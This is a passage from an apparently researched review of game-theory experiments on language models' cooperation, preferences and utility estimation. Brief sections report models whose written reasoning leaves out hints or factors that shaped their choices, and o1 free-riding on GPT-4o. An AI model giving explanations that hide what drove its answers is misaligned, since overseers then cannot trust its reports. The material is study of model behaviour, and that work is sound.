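| Model | First round, x = 1 / 5 / 9 / 10 | After both defected, x = 1 / 5 / 9 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 / 40 / 5 / 14 | 36 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
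| GPT-4o | 50 / 50 / 48 / 50 | 47 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 / 50 / 48 / 8 | 49 / 37 / 24 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 48 / 43 / 19 / 13 |

Gemini fit the prediction best, cooperating less in the first round as the cost x rose, with a few small reversals. GPT-5 kept cooperating in the first round until x reached 10, when it stopped almost completely. At that cost, two players earn the same whether they both cooperate or both defect, so a selfish player has nothing to gain from cooperating, however long the game lasts.

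Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still cooperated in every first round at x = 10, but as the cost rose, GPT-4o and Llama became less willing to resume cooperation after both players had defected. Claude's answers barely changed, and from x = 0 to x = 9 they all fit a simple rule of cooperating unless the partner had just exploited it. It seems more likely that Claude applied this rule without weighing the costs than that it valued cooperation above all of them, since in the one-shot game it wouldn't give up 2 points so that a cooperative partner could gain 3.

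Llama's answers after its partner had exploited it are the hardest to reconcile with a stable preference, because no fixed weight on the partner's points produces them. Llama cooperated in 43, 13, 30, 17 and 5 cases as x rose from 1 to 5, and in 47 cases at x = 10.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. Groups of three agents decided in each of ten rounds whether to put 10 points into a common pot, which the experimenters then multiplied. After getting back its share of the pot, a contributor lost about 6.3 of its 10 points when the multiplier was 1.1, but only about 0.3 when it was 2.9. All three models tested generally cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. This is weak evidence of concern for others, because a higher multiplier also gave the other members more and the prompt told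 each agent to maximize its own payoff.

### The last of ten rounds

Cooperation in the last round of a game is especially informative because no later round can reward it. A player who wants only points should defect once it realizes the game is ending. Players who reason further ahead may see that cooperating in the second-to-last round can't earn anything either, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

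Pal and colleagues had every pair of models, including each model with a copy of itself, play one game of ten rounds. When the prompt said that the interaction would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds in every game and defected in the tenth, while the other four models cooperated to the end. De Melo and colleagues saw the same contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

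Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always cooperated in the last round of the repeated game but never in the one-shot game, although the payoffs were the same. If they simply cared about the other player's points, they should have cooperated in both. They may have wanted to repay a partner that had cooperated nine times. They may also have overlooked that no round would follow, or just continued the pattern in the record of earlier moves.

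The prompts give some reason to suspect that the models failed to reason ahead. In the one-shot game, the models read that "There is no further interaction with the other agent." In the ten-round game, they had to infer this from the length of the game and the current round number, and answer with a single letter. But lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and cooperated to the end. Researchers could add the sentence about no further interaction to the tenth-round prompt. If a model then defected, it had probably overlooked the end of the game in the original test. Continued cooperation would strengthen the case for reciprocity, although the model might still be copying the pattern.

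### Multiplying the payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested how the size of payoffs affects cooperation by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The payoffs were penalties, which players should minimize. In the basic version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received 10. The other two versions multiplied these penalties by 0.1 and by 10. The models played 1,800 ten-round games in five languages.

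The researchers trained a program to recognize four strategies and used it to classify each agent's moves. The share of agents that always defected fell from about 39% with the smallest penalties to about 18% with the largest. GPT-4o's share changed the most, from about 49% to 21%, while Mistral Large's changed by only a few percentage points. This rise in cooperation is puzzling because none of the players described at the start of this section cooperates more as the payoffs grow.

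Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models cooperate more because training rewards considerate answers, especially when the consequences look serious, and because people in the training data behave this way. They did not test either idea. They contrast the models with a mathematical simulation in which about 97% of a population ends up always defecting when the penalties are largest. Its players copy strategies that earn more, and do so more reliably when the differences in payoff are bigger. The simulation describes selection in a population, so it doesn't predict how a single player with fixed preferences would respond to the scale of the payoffs.

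A simpler explanation for some of the change is that the models misread the penalties. Multiplying the penalties by 0.1 produced values such as 0.2 and 0.6, and most of the fall in constant defection came between this version and the basic one. Huynh and colleagues (2025) used the same three scales and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misunderstand the units in the Vietnamese version with the smallest penalties, and tried to make its penalties as large as possible. A model that makes this mistake will defect or cooperate for reasons unrelated to its partner.

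Huynh and colleagues tested three small open models with penalties multiplied by up to 1,000. These models also cooperated more once the penalties rose above the smallest values, but they cooperated most when the multiplier was 1 or 10. If they were cooperating to spare their partner a large penalty, they should not cooperate less when the penalty is even larger. Perhaps they handle ordinary-sized numbers more reliably.

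These rates also don't describe the models' default dispositions, because the experimenters gave every agent a cooperative or a selfish personality. The results show how scale affects models playing an assigned character. The effect was also modest. In one analysis, the size of the penalties explained about 2.5% of the variation in strategy.

### Larger stakes in money

In one experiment, 162 Japanese students played one-shot games for 100, 200 or 400 yen and cooperated less as the stakes rose. Two 2024 studies compared language models' behavior with these results and reached opposite conclusions. Both used models that are now several generations old.

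*Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) asked models to imagine that they were Japanese students and to choose between keeping an amount of yen and sending it to another player, who would receive double. Each model was run 400 times. As the stakes rose from 100 to 400 yen, GPT-3.5's cooperation rate increased from 53% to 64% and Gemini 1.0 Pro's from 57% to 65%, while GPT-4's stayed between 7% and 9%. Real Japanese students had cooperated less as the stakes rose, but none of the models did.

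Each simulated student played for all three amounts. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whichever amount came first. The order of the questions affected their choices more than the amount did. Polachek and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's and Gemini's average rates were close to the students' rate for 100 yen, so a researcher who ignored the order could have concluded that these two models imitate people well.

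Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) conclude in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* that some do. They began with a simpler test, in which a model evaluated three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points. They tried every combination of labels, values and order, and measured the probability the model assigned to the words "best" and "worst" as descriptions of each option. Only five of 19 open models tended to favour the options with more points. The labels influenced smaller models more.

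Four of those five models then faced two dilemmas, one about sharing an air conditioner with a roommate and the other about sharing a life-support system. Solar, Mistral and Llama 2 preferred to cooperate in the first, but all four models leaned towards self-interest in the second. Roberts and colleagues conclude that Solar and Mistral have "human-like" preferences for cooperation that depend on the stakes, as the students' did.

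The change of labels makes this a better test of stability than most, but the two dilemmas differ in much more than their stakes. The first is about comfort and gives its payoffs as temperatures, while the second is about survival and gives them as numbers. Someone may share an air conditioner but refuse to share life support without generally cooperating less when more is at stake. Polachek and colleagues changed only the amount of money, and they did not find that the models they tested cooperated less when the stakes were higher.

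### Different words for the same game

Polachek and colleagues also reworded their prompt so that the models chose between "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", with the same consequences. GPT-4 had cooperated in about 8% of games before the change, but cooperated in none of nearly 1,200 after it. At 400 yen, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 64% to 47%, while Gemini's fell only from 65% to 60%.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) adapted an experiment in which people played prisoner's dilemmas of different lengths. Some games were described as lasting exactly one round, and others as having zero probability of continuing after the first round, which amounts to the same thing. People cooperated 10% of the time under the first description and 9% under the second. The combined rates for six language models were 16% under the first and 33% under the second.

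Most of this difference came from the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of the games described as lasting one round and in all of the games described as having zero probability of continuing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 25% and 62.5%. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated under either description. Zheng and colleagues suggest that any mention of a possible future can trigger cooperation, even when its stated probability is zero. Each model made only a few dozen choices per description, but the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too large to be due to chance.

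Some changes of wording have no effect. Pal and colleagues describe a study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 behaved consistently in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters renamed the actions or replaced points with dollars or coins.

The language of the prompt also affects the choices. Across the three larger models in the 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues, the share of agents that always defected ranged from 22% in English to 30% in Arabic. Among the small open models, it ranged from 10% in Vietnamese to 34% in Arabic. The researchers suspect that each language evokes cultural norms from the training data. But their 2025 study is inconsistent about which languages favour defection. The main text groups Vietnamese with Arabic as the languages that do, while the appendix reports the most constant defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese.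 Until a stable pattern emerges, differences in translation or in the models' command of each language are at least as plausible an explanation.

### Does sensitivity to wording disprove preferences?

Huynh and colleagues (2025) write that such behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals" and attribute it to statistical patterns from training combined with the context. They state this in their introduction and did not test it. They later use the term "behavioural intention", but mean only a rule that connects past moves to the next one. Roberts and colleagues likewise define a preference by the probabilities that a model gives to evaluative words. The two groups disagree less than their language suggests, because Roberts and colleagues report a default disposition, not the kind of motive that Huynh and colleagues deny.

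A model's choices can change with the wording even if it has preferences, as people's do. In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, for example, the names of the actions influenced the players, but nobody concludes that these people didn't care about money. Wording can change what a player believes about its partner or the kind of situation it is in without changing its preferences. Still, people played the same way whether a game was described as having one round or as having zero probability of another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played differently, so its preferences over outcomes, if it had any, were a poorer guide to its behavior than people's were to theirs.

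Adding an instruction is a different kind of change because it gives the model a goal. Claude Sonnet 4's switch to constant defection shows that an instructed goal can replace its default disposition, but doesn't show that it had no such disposition. Still, a default that one short sentence can remove offers little protection if a user asks the model to exploit somebody.

Researchers can test for a preference separate from the effects of wording by randomly varying the labels, order and language and checking whether the payoffs still affect the model's choices on average. If they do, the wording only adds noise. Otherwise, the original choices were responses to a particular text. Roberts and colleagues did this for labels, but no study described here has done it with recent models and a range of costs in a one-shot game.

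Of the models that Pal and colleagues tested, GPT-5 comes closest to having a stable preference, and it seems to prefer points for itself. Gemini also responds to costs and to the length of the game, though less sharply than GPT-5. In repeated games, Claude follows a cooperative rule that hardly depends on the payoffs. GPT-4o cooperates readily when a prompt describes cooperation as giving, but not at all when it chooses between L and R in a one-shot game. It may have a real disposition to be generous when a situation seems to call for it, but we should not expect it to show the same concern when harm to someone else appears only as a number in a table.

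## Experiments that change what the model believes about the other player

A selfish player has a reason to cooperate if it expects its partner to make the same choice. Researchers can test whether language models cooperate for this reason by changing only what they tell a model about its partner, while keeping the payoffs and the instructed goal fixed. If a model instructed to maximize its own points starts cooperating when told that its partner thinks the same way, its cooperation need not involve any concern for the partner.

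### Telling models how similar their partner is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Their prompt followed the one in *CoopEval*, including the instruction to maximize total points. They then told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, where similarity means how alike their reasoning is when they face the same strategic problem. They also told it that each agent was independently trying to maximize its own points and that the other agent had the same information. The researchers set X themselves, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and collected 10 answers from each model at each value.

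An earlier version of the prompt said only that the model was X% similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean similar style or values, so the researchers reworded the prompt to refer to decision-making. The new wording helps separate two explanations for cooperation, because a model might treat a partner with similar values better without expecting that partner to make the same choice.

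Without a score, all but GPT-4o defected. When given a score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its rate fell back to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score, and its cooperation rate rose only slowly.

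Altruism can't explain why the six models switched. At every score, cooperating lost them 1 point and gave the partner 2, so an altruist who thought this worthwhile would also have cooperated at a score of 0%.

### An equilibrium for players who think alike

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. Kundu and colleagues propose a variant for similar players. Suppose everyone uses the same strategy, and a player considering a switch expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to stay put. The shared strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, each player expects to switch alone, which gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, each expects everyone to switch together, so the players settle on the shared strategy that earns each of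 them the most.

In the standard table, mutual defection earns each player 1 point, and mutual cooperation earns each player 2. Let b be the probability a player assigns to its partner switching if it switches. From mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation gets 2 points if the partner also switches and 0 if it doesn't. That averages 2b, so switching raises its expected score when b is above 1/2. From mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection gets 1 point if the partner also switches and 3 if it doesn't. That averages 3 − 2b, so switching raises its expected score only when b is below 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2.

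This threshold is equivalent to the 3/4 chance of a match that a selfish player needed in the earlier calculation. That calculation assumed that a partner who doesn't match does the opposite, so even unrelated choices can match half the time. But b measures only how much the player's own choice should change the player's estimate of how likely the partner is to cooperate.

Models made both calculations. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that the partner would copy it with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. It calculated 0.8 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and worked out that cooperating earns more points above 50%. At 80%, Claude calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which are the values for a partner that matches its choice 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. With such a partner, cooperating earns more points only above 75%. Since the scores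 rose in steps of 10, a player using Qwen's method would cooperate fully from 60%, and one using Claude's from 80%. The six models reached full cooperation within this range, though a few sample answers aren't enough to tell which method each model generally used.

Kundu and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 1/2, and it did not qualitatively change the models' choices. Raising the payoff from mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 points, while keeping the cost of cooperating at 1, lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost always at scores between 10% and 30%. The researchers also ran Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, it defected below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and cooperated above it, exactly as the theory predicts.

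The theory did worse in a public goods game with three players. Every member received half a unit for each unit contributed, so a player who contributed alone lost half a unit, and each partner who followed brought half a unit back. With two partners, the threshold is again 1/2. But only Gemini contributed at high rates once the score reached 60%. DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50%, there is only a 25% chance that both partners follow. This is not a good reason for a player who wants the most points on average to contribute less, because the average depends on the expected number of followers, which is one.

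Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how models choose, and leave open whether a rational player should choose this way. A player who follows causal decision theory would defect at every score, as GPT-5.4 mini did. That doesn't make it more selfish than the six models that switched, since all of them had the same selfish aim. The researchers also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. If this trend continues, future models may cooperate more with similar partners without becoming kinder.

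### The reasons that models write down

The models explained their choices before answering, and Kundu and colleagues had another model check these explanations for 17 kinds of reason. Maximizing one's own payoff was a common reason in every model and at every score. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent.

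Models also used similarity to argue for defecting. At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that defecting was better whatever the partner did, and that both players would defect because they reasoned in the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument at 100%, although at 80% it had treated the score as a probability and cooperated. This may explain why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores. It first concluded that defection was dominant and then inferred that its copy would agree, without asking what the copy would do if Haiku itself cooperated.

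A model's written reasoning doesn't always mention what caused its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an authority favours one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mention relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Reasoning models do better than others on such tests, according to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), but they can still leave out key factors.

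*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete but not false. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. A hint could also influence the answer partly through an explanation that never mentioned it.

These findings make the absence of concern for total payoffs hard to interpret, because a model may leave out a reason that influenced it. The prompt also set self-interest as the aim, so models may have been repeating their instructions. The explanations based on similarity have better support, because the models' choices changed with the score and the payoffs much as the written calculations imply. But Gemini also switched from defection to cooperation when it gave a decision without written reasoning. It may be able to do the calculation without writing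 it down, or it may have learned to associate similarity with cooperation. More reasoning did make its switch sharper, which suggests that the calculation influenced its choices when it reasoned at length.

### Responding to uninformative scores

Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so they had no good evidence that their partner would choose as they did. They may have guessed that the score was high, or the mention of similarity may have been enough to suggest cooperation.

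In some prompts, Kundu and colleagues then attributed the score to both agents' answers to moral dilemmas, personality questions or problems in decision theory. In others, they attributed it to coin tosses or die rolls that an external process had generated for each agent. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random sequences differently from the informative tests. Even so, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the random sequences matched completely.

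The prompt may be partly at fault. After describing the test, it stated that, based on the results, the other agent's decision-making was X% similar. A model could accept this statement without considering whether coin tosses could support it. But the prompt also told models to think hard about how important the test was, so they had some reason to question the statement.

Kundu and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the percentages, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Gemma's and Claude's responses therefore depended on the wording as well as on the expected chance of a match.

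When the models received real similarity scores, based on agreement between their answers to Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level academic questions), they almost always defected because their answers differed so much. The scores were much higher when each model instead judged another's similarity from its answers and explanations. The average payoffs imply that the cooperation rate rose from about 2% to 62%, although the models were the same.

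A model might also infer similarity from its partner's past behaviour, which, unlike a made-up score, can contain real evidence about the partner. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk et al., 2026) reports that model agents that plan ahead consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The paper explains this with a theoretical agent that is uncertain about how it makes its own decisions. When this agent finds itself inclined to cooperate, it takes that as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

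### Playing copies, other models and people

If models favour their own kind, they should treat a partner better when they believe it is a copy. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to contribute to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally between the players. Some prompts described the partner as "another AI agent", while others gave it the model's own name. The second description was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

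The table shows how much the model's own name changed its average contribution per round when both players had the same aim.

| Model | Aim: common good | No aim | Aim: own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

Contributions rose under the selfish aim, fell when the models were supposed to pursue the common good, and barely changed when they had no aim. A general preference for copies should have raised contributions under every aim. The rise under the selfish aim fits correlated choice. In a single round, a player loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes and gains 0.8 for each point its partner contributes. A selfish player should therefore contribute if doing so makes its partner at least 25 percentage points more likely to contribute. Correlated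 choice doesn't explain why models with the cooperative aim gave less, but Long and Teplica suggest that they may have done so to guard against defection.

The pattern did not hold when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models of their partner's name in every round and no longer asked for reasoning. With the same aims as in the table, the average differences shrank to less than 0.7 points, and GPT-4o and Claude generally gave less to a supposed copy. In a third experiment, four real copies played together. With the cooperative aim, Claude gave up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, the reverse of its earlier response. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

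In the experiment where the models gave their reasoning, they rarely commented on playing themselves, even though the partner's name changed their contributions. Their explanations therefore seem to have omitted something that affected their choices, much as explanations in the hint tests do.

Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, more directly separated the effect of playing a copy from the effect of correlated choices, using over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This is the best evidence here against favour toward copies, because a model that cared about copies as such should have cooperated more with them than with equally correlated strangers.

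Similar models may also do well together because they understand each other. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared how 23 open-weight models represent the same texts internally, then had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, play games. Pairs with more similar representations earned more in a public goods game and in a game where two players each demand part of a dollar and get nothing if their demands add up to more than a dollar. But these pairs were also better at guessing a partner's secret word from a one-word hint, which depends more on shared associations than on generosity. The link was strongest for similarity in the models' early layers, and Potter and colleagues suggest that shared basic meanings of words may explain it. The results are correlational, so something else that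 similar models share could also be responsible.

The mix of models in a game can affect the results even without favouritism. In mixed groups studied by Li and Shirado, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and cooperation declined as the share of reasoning models grew.

Telling a model that its partner is a person can change what it expects that partner to do. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested 28 models on a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. If every player reasons fully, they all choose zero. Twelve models moved quickly to zero against other AIs but guessed around 20 against humans, apparently because they expected people to reason less thoroughly. A model with such beliefs might cooperate at different rates with people and AIs even if it cared equally about both.

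In experiments on group favouritism, an agent often divides points between two others. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), for example, agents divided payoffs between a member of their own group and a member of a group they believed was human. Any choice that was better for one recipient was worse for the other, though the gain and the loss could differ in size. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, notes that favouritism did not reduce the allocating agent's own payoff in any published experiment of this type. When agents could keep points for themselves, the large effect of a group label alone fell sharply in every model that had shown it.

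Chen then gave 15 models invented histories of how group members had behaved. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the groups had treated everyone equally, and it reversed when the model's own group had favoured the other group. The models seem to have followed the behaviour they were shown, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed loyalty to their own group.

Outside games, *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that models mostly preferred product and paper descriptions written by language models to those written by people, and did so more often than human judges. This could disadvantage people who compete with AI systems to be chosen by a model. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in the same data. A shared taste in writing would lead models to prefer model-written text even if authorship itself had no effect on their choices.

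## Estimating a model's utility function from its choices

Most of the experiments described so far vary one feature of a test and check whether the cooperation rate changes. Economists often also estimate the player's utility function. They assume a form for it, such as the player's own points plus *a* times the partner's points, and search for the weight *a* that best predicts a large number of choices. A good estimate should also predict what the player will do in new games.

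### From choices to weights

If cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner m points, it changes an altruist's utility by m*a* − 1. So if the player cooperates when m is 2, that shows only that *a* is at least 1/2. Changing the payoffs narrows the range. If the same player defects when m is 1.5, *a* must also be below 2/3.

Players are rarely this consistent. Researchers therefore add a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The most common one is the logit rule:

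probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × D))

Here D is the utility of cooperating minus the utility of defecting, and s measures how strongly D affects the player's choice. If s is 0, the player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and if s is very large, the player almost always takes the action with higher utility.

Suppose a model cooperates in 73% of runs when m is 2. An altruist with *a* = 0.6 and s = 5 would do this, but so would one with *a* = 1 and s = 1, who cares more about the partner and chooses more erratically. When m is 1.5, the first would cooperate 38% of the time and the second 62%, so running the model at both values of m shows which description fits.

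With more choices and weights, a computer does the search. For each candidate set of weights, it calculates the probability of every observed choice and multiplies these probabilities. The weights that give the highest product are the estimate.

The search always returns some weights, even if the player picks the first option on every list. Researchers should therefore check whether the estimate predicts choices they left out of the search, preferably in games with different payoffs or rules.

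### Separating preferences from beliefs

An early study, *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023), shows why beliefs matter. It had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 5.

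Bauer and colleagues used a prompt that gave the model no goal and asked it for five answers at once: its move as first mover, its responses to cooperation and to defection, and its estimates of how often a person would cooperate after each of its possible first moves. They ran the prompt 200 times per model and compared the answers with those of 96 people in an earlier experiment.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
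|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 24% | 88% | 56% |
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 65% | 93% | 47% |
| Cooperates after the partner defected | 69.5% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Expected cooperation after cooperating first | 59% | 65% | 49% |
| Expected cooperation after defecting first | 69% | 59% | 20% |

Except for GPT-3.5 as first mover, the models cooperated more than people did. They also overestimated how often people cooperate. Only 47% of people cooperated after the other player cooperated, and 16% did so after the other player defected.

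A selfish first mover may cooperate if it expects its partner to cooperate in return, so GPT-4's 88% cooperation rate could reflect optimism rather than regard for the partner. Its stated beliefs make this unlikely. GPT-4 expected people to cooperate almost as often after a defection as after cooperation, so a player with its average beliefs would expect about 34 points from defecting and only 21 from cooperating. Its beliefs did predict its first moves, though. When it thought a partner was 10 percentage points more likely to return cooperation, it was 9 percentage points more likely to cooperate. GPT-3.5 expected defection to make its partner more cooperative, which would be a good reason to defect, but its beliefs did not predict its first moves.

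The second mover's choices don't depend on beliefs, so they reveal more about preferences. Returning cooperation costs 20 points and gives the partner 25 more, so an altruist does it if *a* is at least 0.8. Cooperating after a defection costs 5 points and gives the partner 40 more, so *a* need only be 1/8. Bauer and colleagues used Charness and Rabin's utility function, which allows one weight on the partner's points when the player is ahead and another when it is behind. GPT-4 cooperated in both cases in 64% of its runs. These choices give only lower bounds on its weights, 0.8 when ahead and 1/8 when behind.

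With suitable weights, this function accounted for 97% of GPT-4's sets of answers, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's and 79% of people's. A purely selfish function accounted for 2.5%, 0.5% and 26%. Bauer and colleagues concluded that GPT pursues the welfare of both players "hyper-rationally". But they chose the weights separately for each pattern of moves, and the same procedure accounted for 72.5% of randomly generated answers. They used only one set of payoffs, so they could not check whether the weights predicted anything new. The results rule out simple selfishness for nearly all of GPT-4's answers, but they are weak evidence that a particular utility function guided the answers.

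### Reading utilities from a model's output scores

The logit rule is an assumption about how people choose, but software actually uses it to draw a language model's next piece of text. When a model has to answer A or B, it computes a score for each letter, and the software applies the logit rule to the scores, with s equal to 1 divided by the temperature. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster therefore treated the scores as utilities. They read the scores directly from seven open-weight models and estimated five closed models' preferences mostly from repeated answers.

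Their study concerns financial risk, not cooperation. The models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary. The results therefore don't measure how much a model cares about a partner, but they do show how far researchers can trust a utility function estimated from forced choices.

Any set of scores fits the logit rule, even a meaningless one. Scores count as utilities only if they depend stably on what the options contain. Buchanan and Foster checked this with six tests, on which a perfect result is 1.

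| Test | What a consistent model does | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the listed options | 0.76 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Favours A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.86 to 1 |
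| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins the list | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on how the options were presented. When offered two identical portfolios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 almost always chose the one in the same position. This bias can also determine the choice between two options of nearly equal value. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect from most of their measurements by asking every question twice, with the positions swapped, and averaging the results.

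The effect of adding a worse third option is harder to correct for. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds between the original two portfolios. An altruism weight could have the same problem. In the example with *a* = 0.6, the estimate came from how much the cooperation rate changed between two values of m, so anything else that shifts the odds could distort it.

Buchanan and Foster then estimated how much each model dislikes risk. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus r times the sum of the squares of that return and the standard deviation, with both in percentage points. All twelve models disliked risk, with r ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. This difference is large in practice. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. A model with r = 0.003 favours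 the riskier portfolio, while a model with r = 0.011 favours the safer one.

The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated much less when it reasoned in writing first, so a utility function that describes a model's immediate answers may not describe the choices that model makes after reasoning.

### Recovering a planted preference

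Researchers can test an estimation method on a language model by giving the model a preference, through a prompt or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and seeing whether the method recovers it. They can't check estimates for people this way because they never know a person's true utility function.

Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model until the gap between its scores for two portfolios matched the gap in utility for a chosen value of r, then tested it on pairs that were not in the training data. They estimated r as 0.000087 when the chosen value was 0.0001, and as 0.00456 when it was 0.0045. These estimates are close, although both chosen values lie slightly outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by the reported standard errors. Both fine-tuned versions also scored above 0.98 for reflexivity, compared with 0.84 before training, so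 training can reduce the influence of an option's position.

Giving a model a social preference has proved harder. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first tested an unmodified GPT-4o on a sequential prisoner's dilemma with six sets of payoffs, a trust game and a game about splitting money. The prompt limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning.

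In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's cooperation hardly changed with the payoffs. As first mover, it cooperated in 94% to 100% of runs under every set of payoffs, while people cooperated 18% to 43% of the time. When the other player cooperated first, GPT-4o cooperated in 90% to 100% of runs, compared with 15% to 50% for people. It almost never cooperated after a defection. Raising the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made no difference.

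Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function with three weights. Two come from Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. α applies when the player earns less than its partner, and β applies when it earns more. The third, κ, is the weight on what the player would earn if its partner followed the same strategy, which is a way to represent Kant's rule about universal laws. With the standard one-shot payoffs, a player with no other concern for its partner cooperates if κ is at least 1/2.

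The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each. One copy learned from the best choices of a selfish player, and the other from those of a "moral" player with κ = 0.5. The researchers estimated the weights again from the fine-tuned models' choices in all three games.

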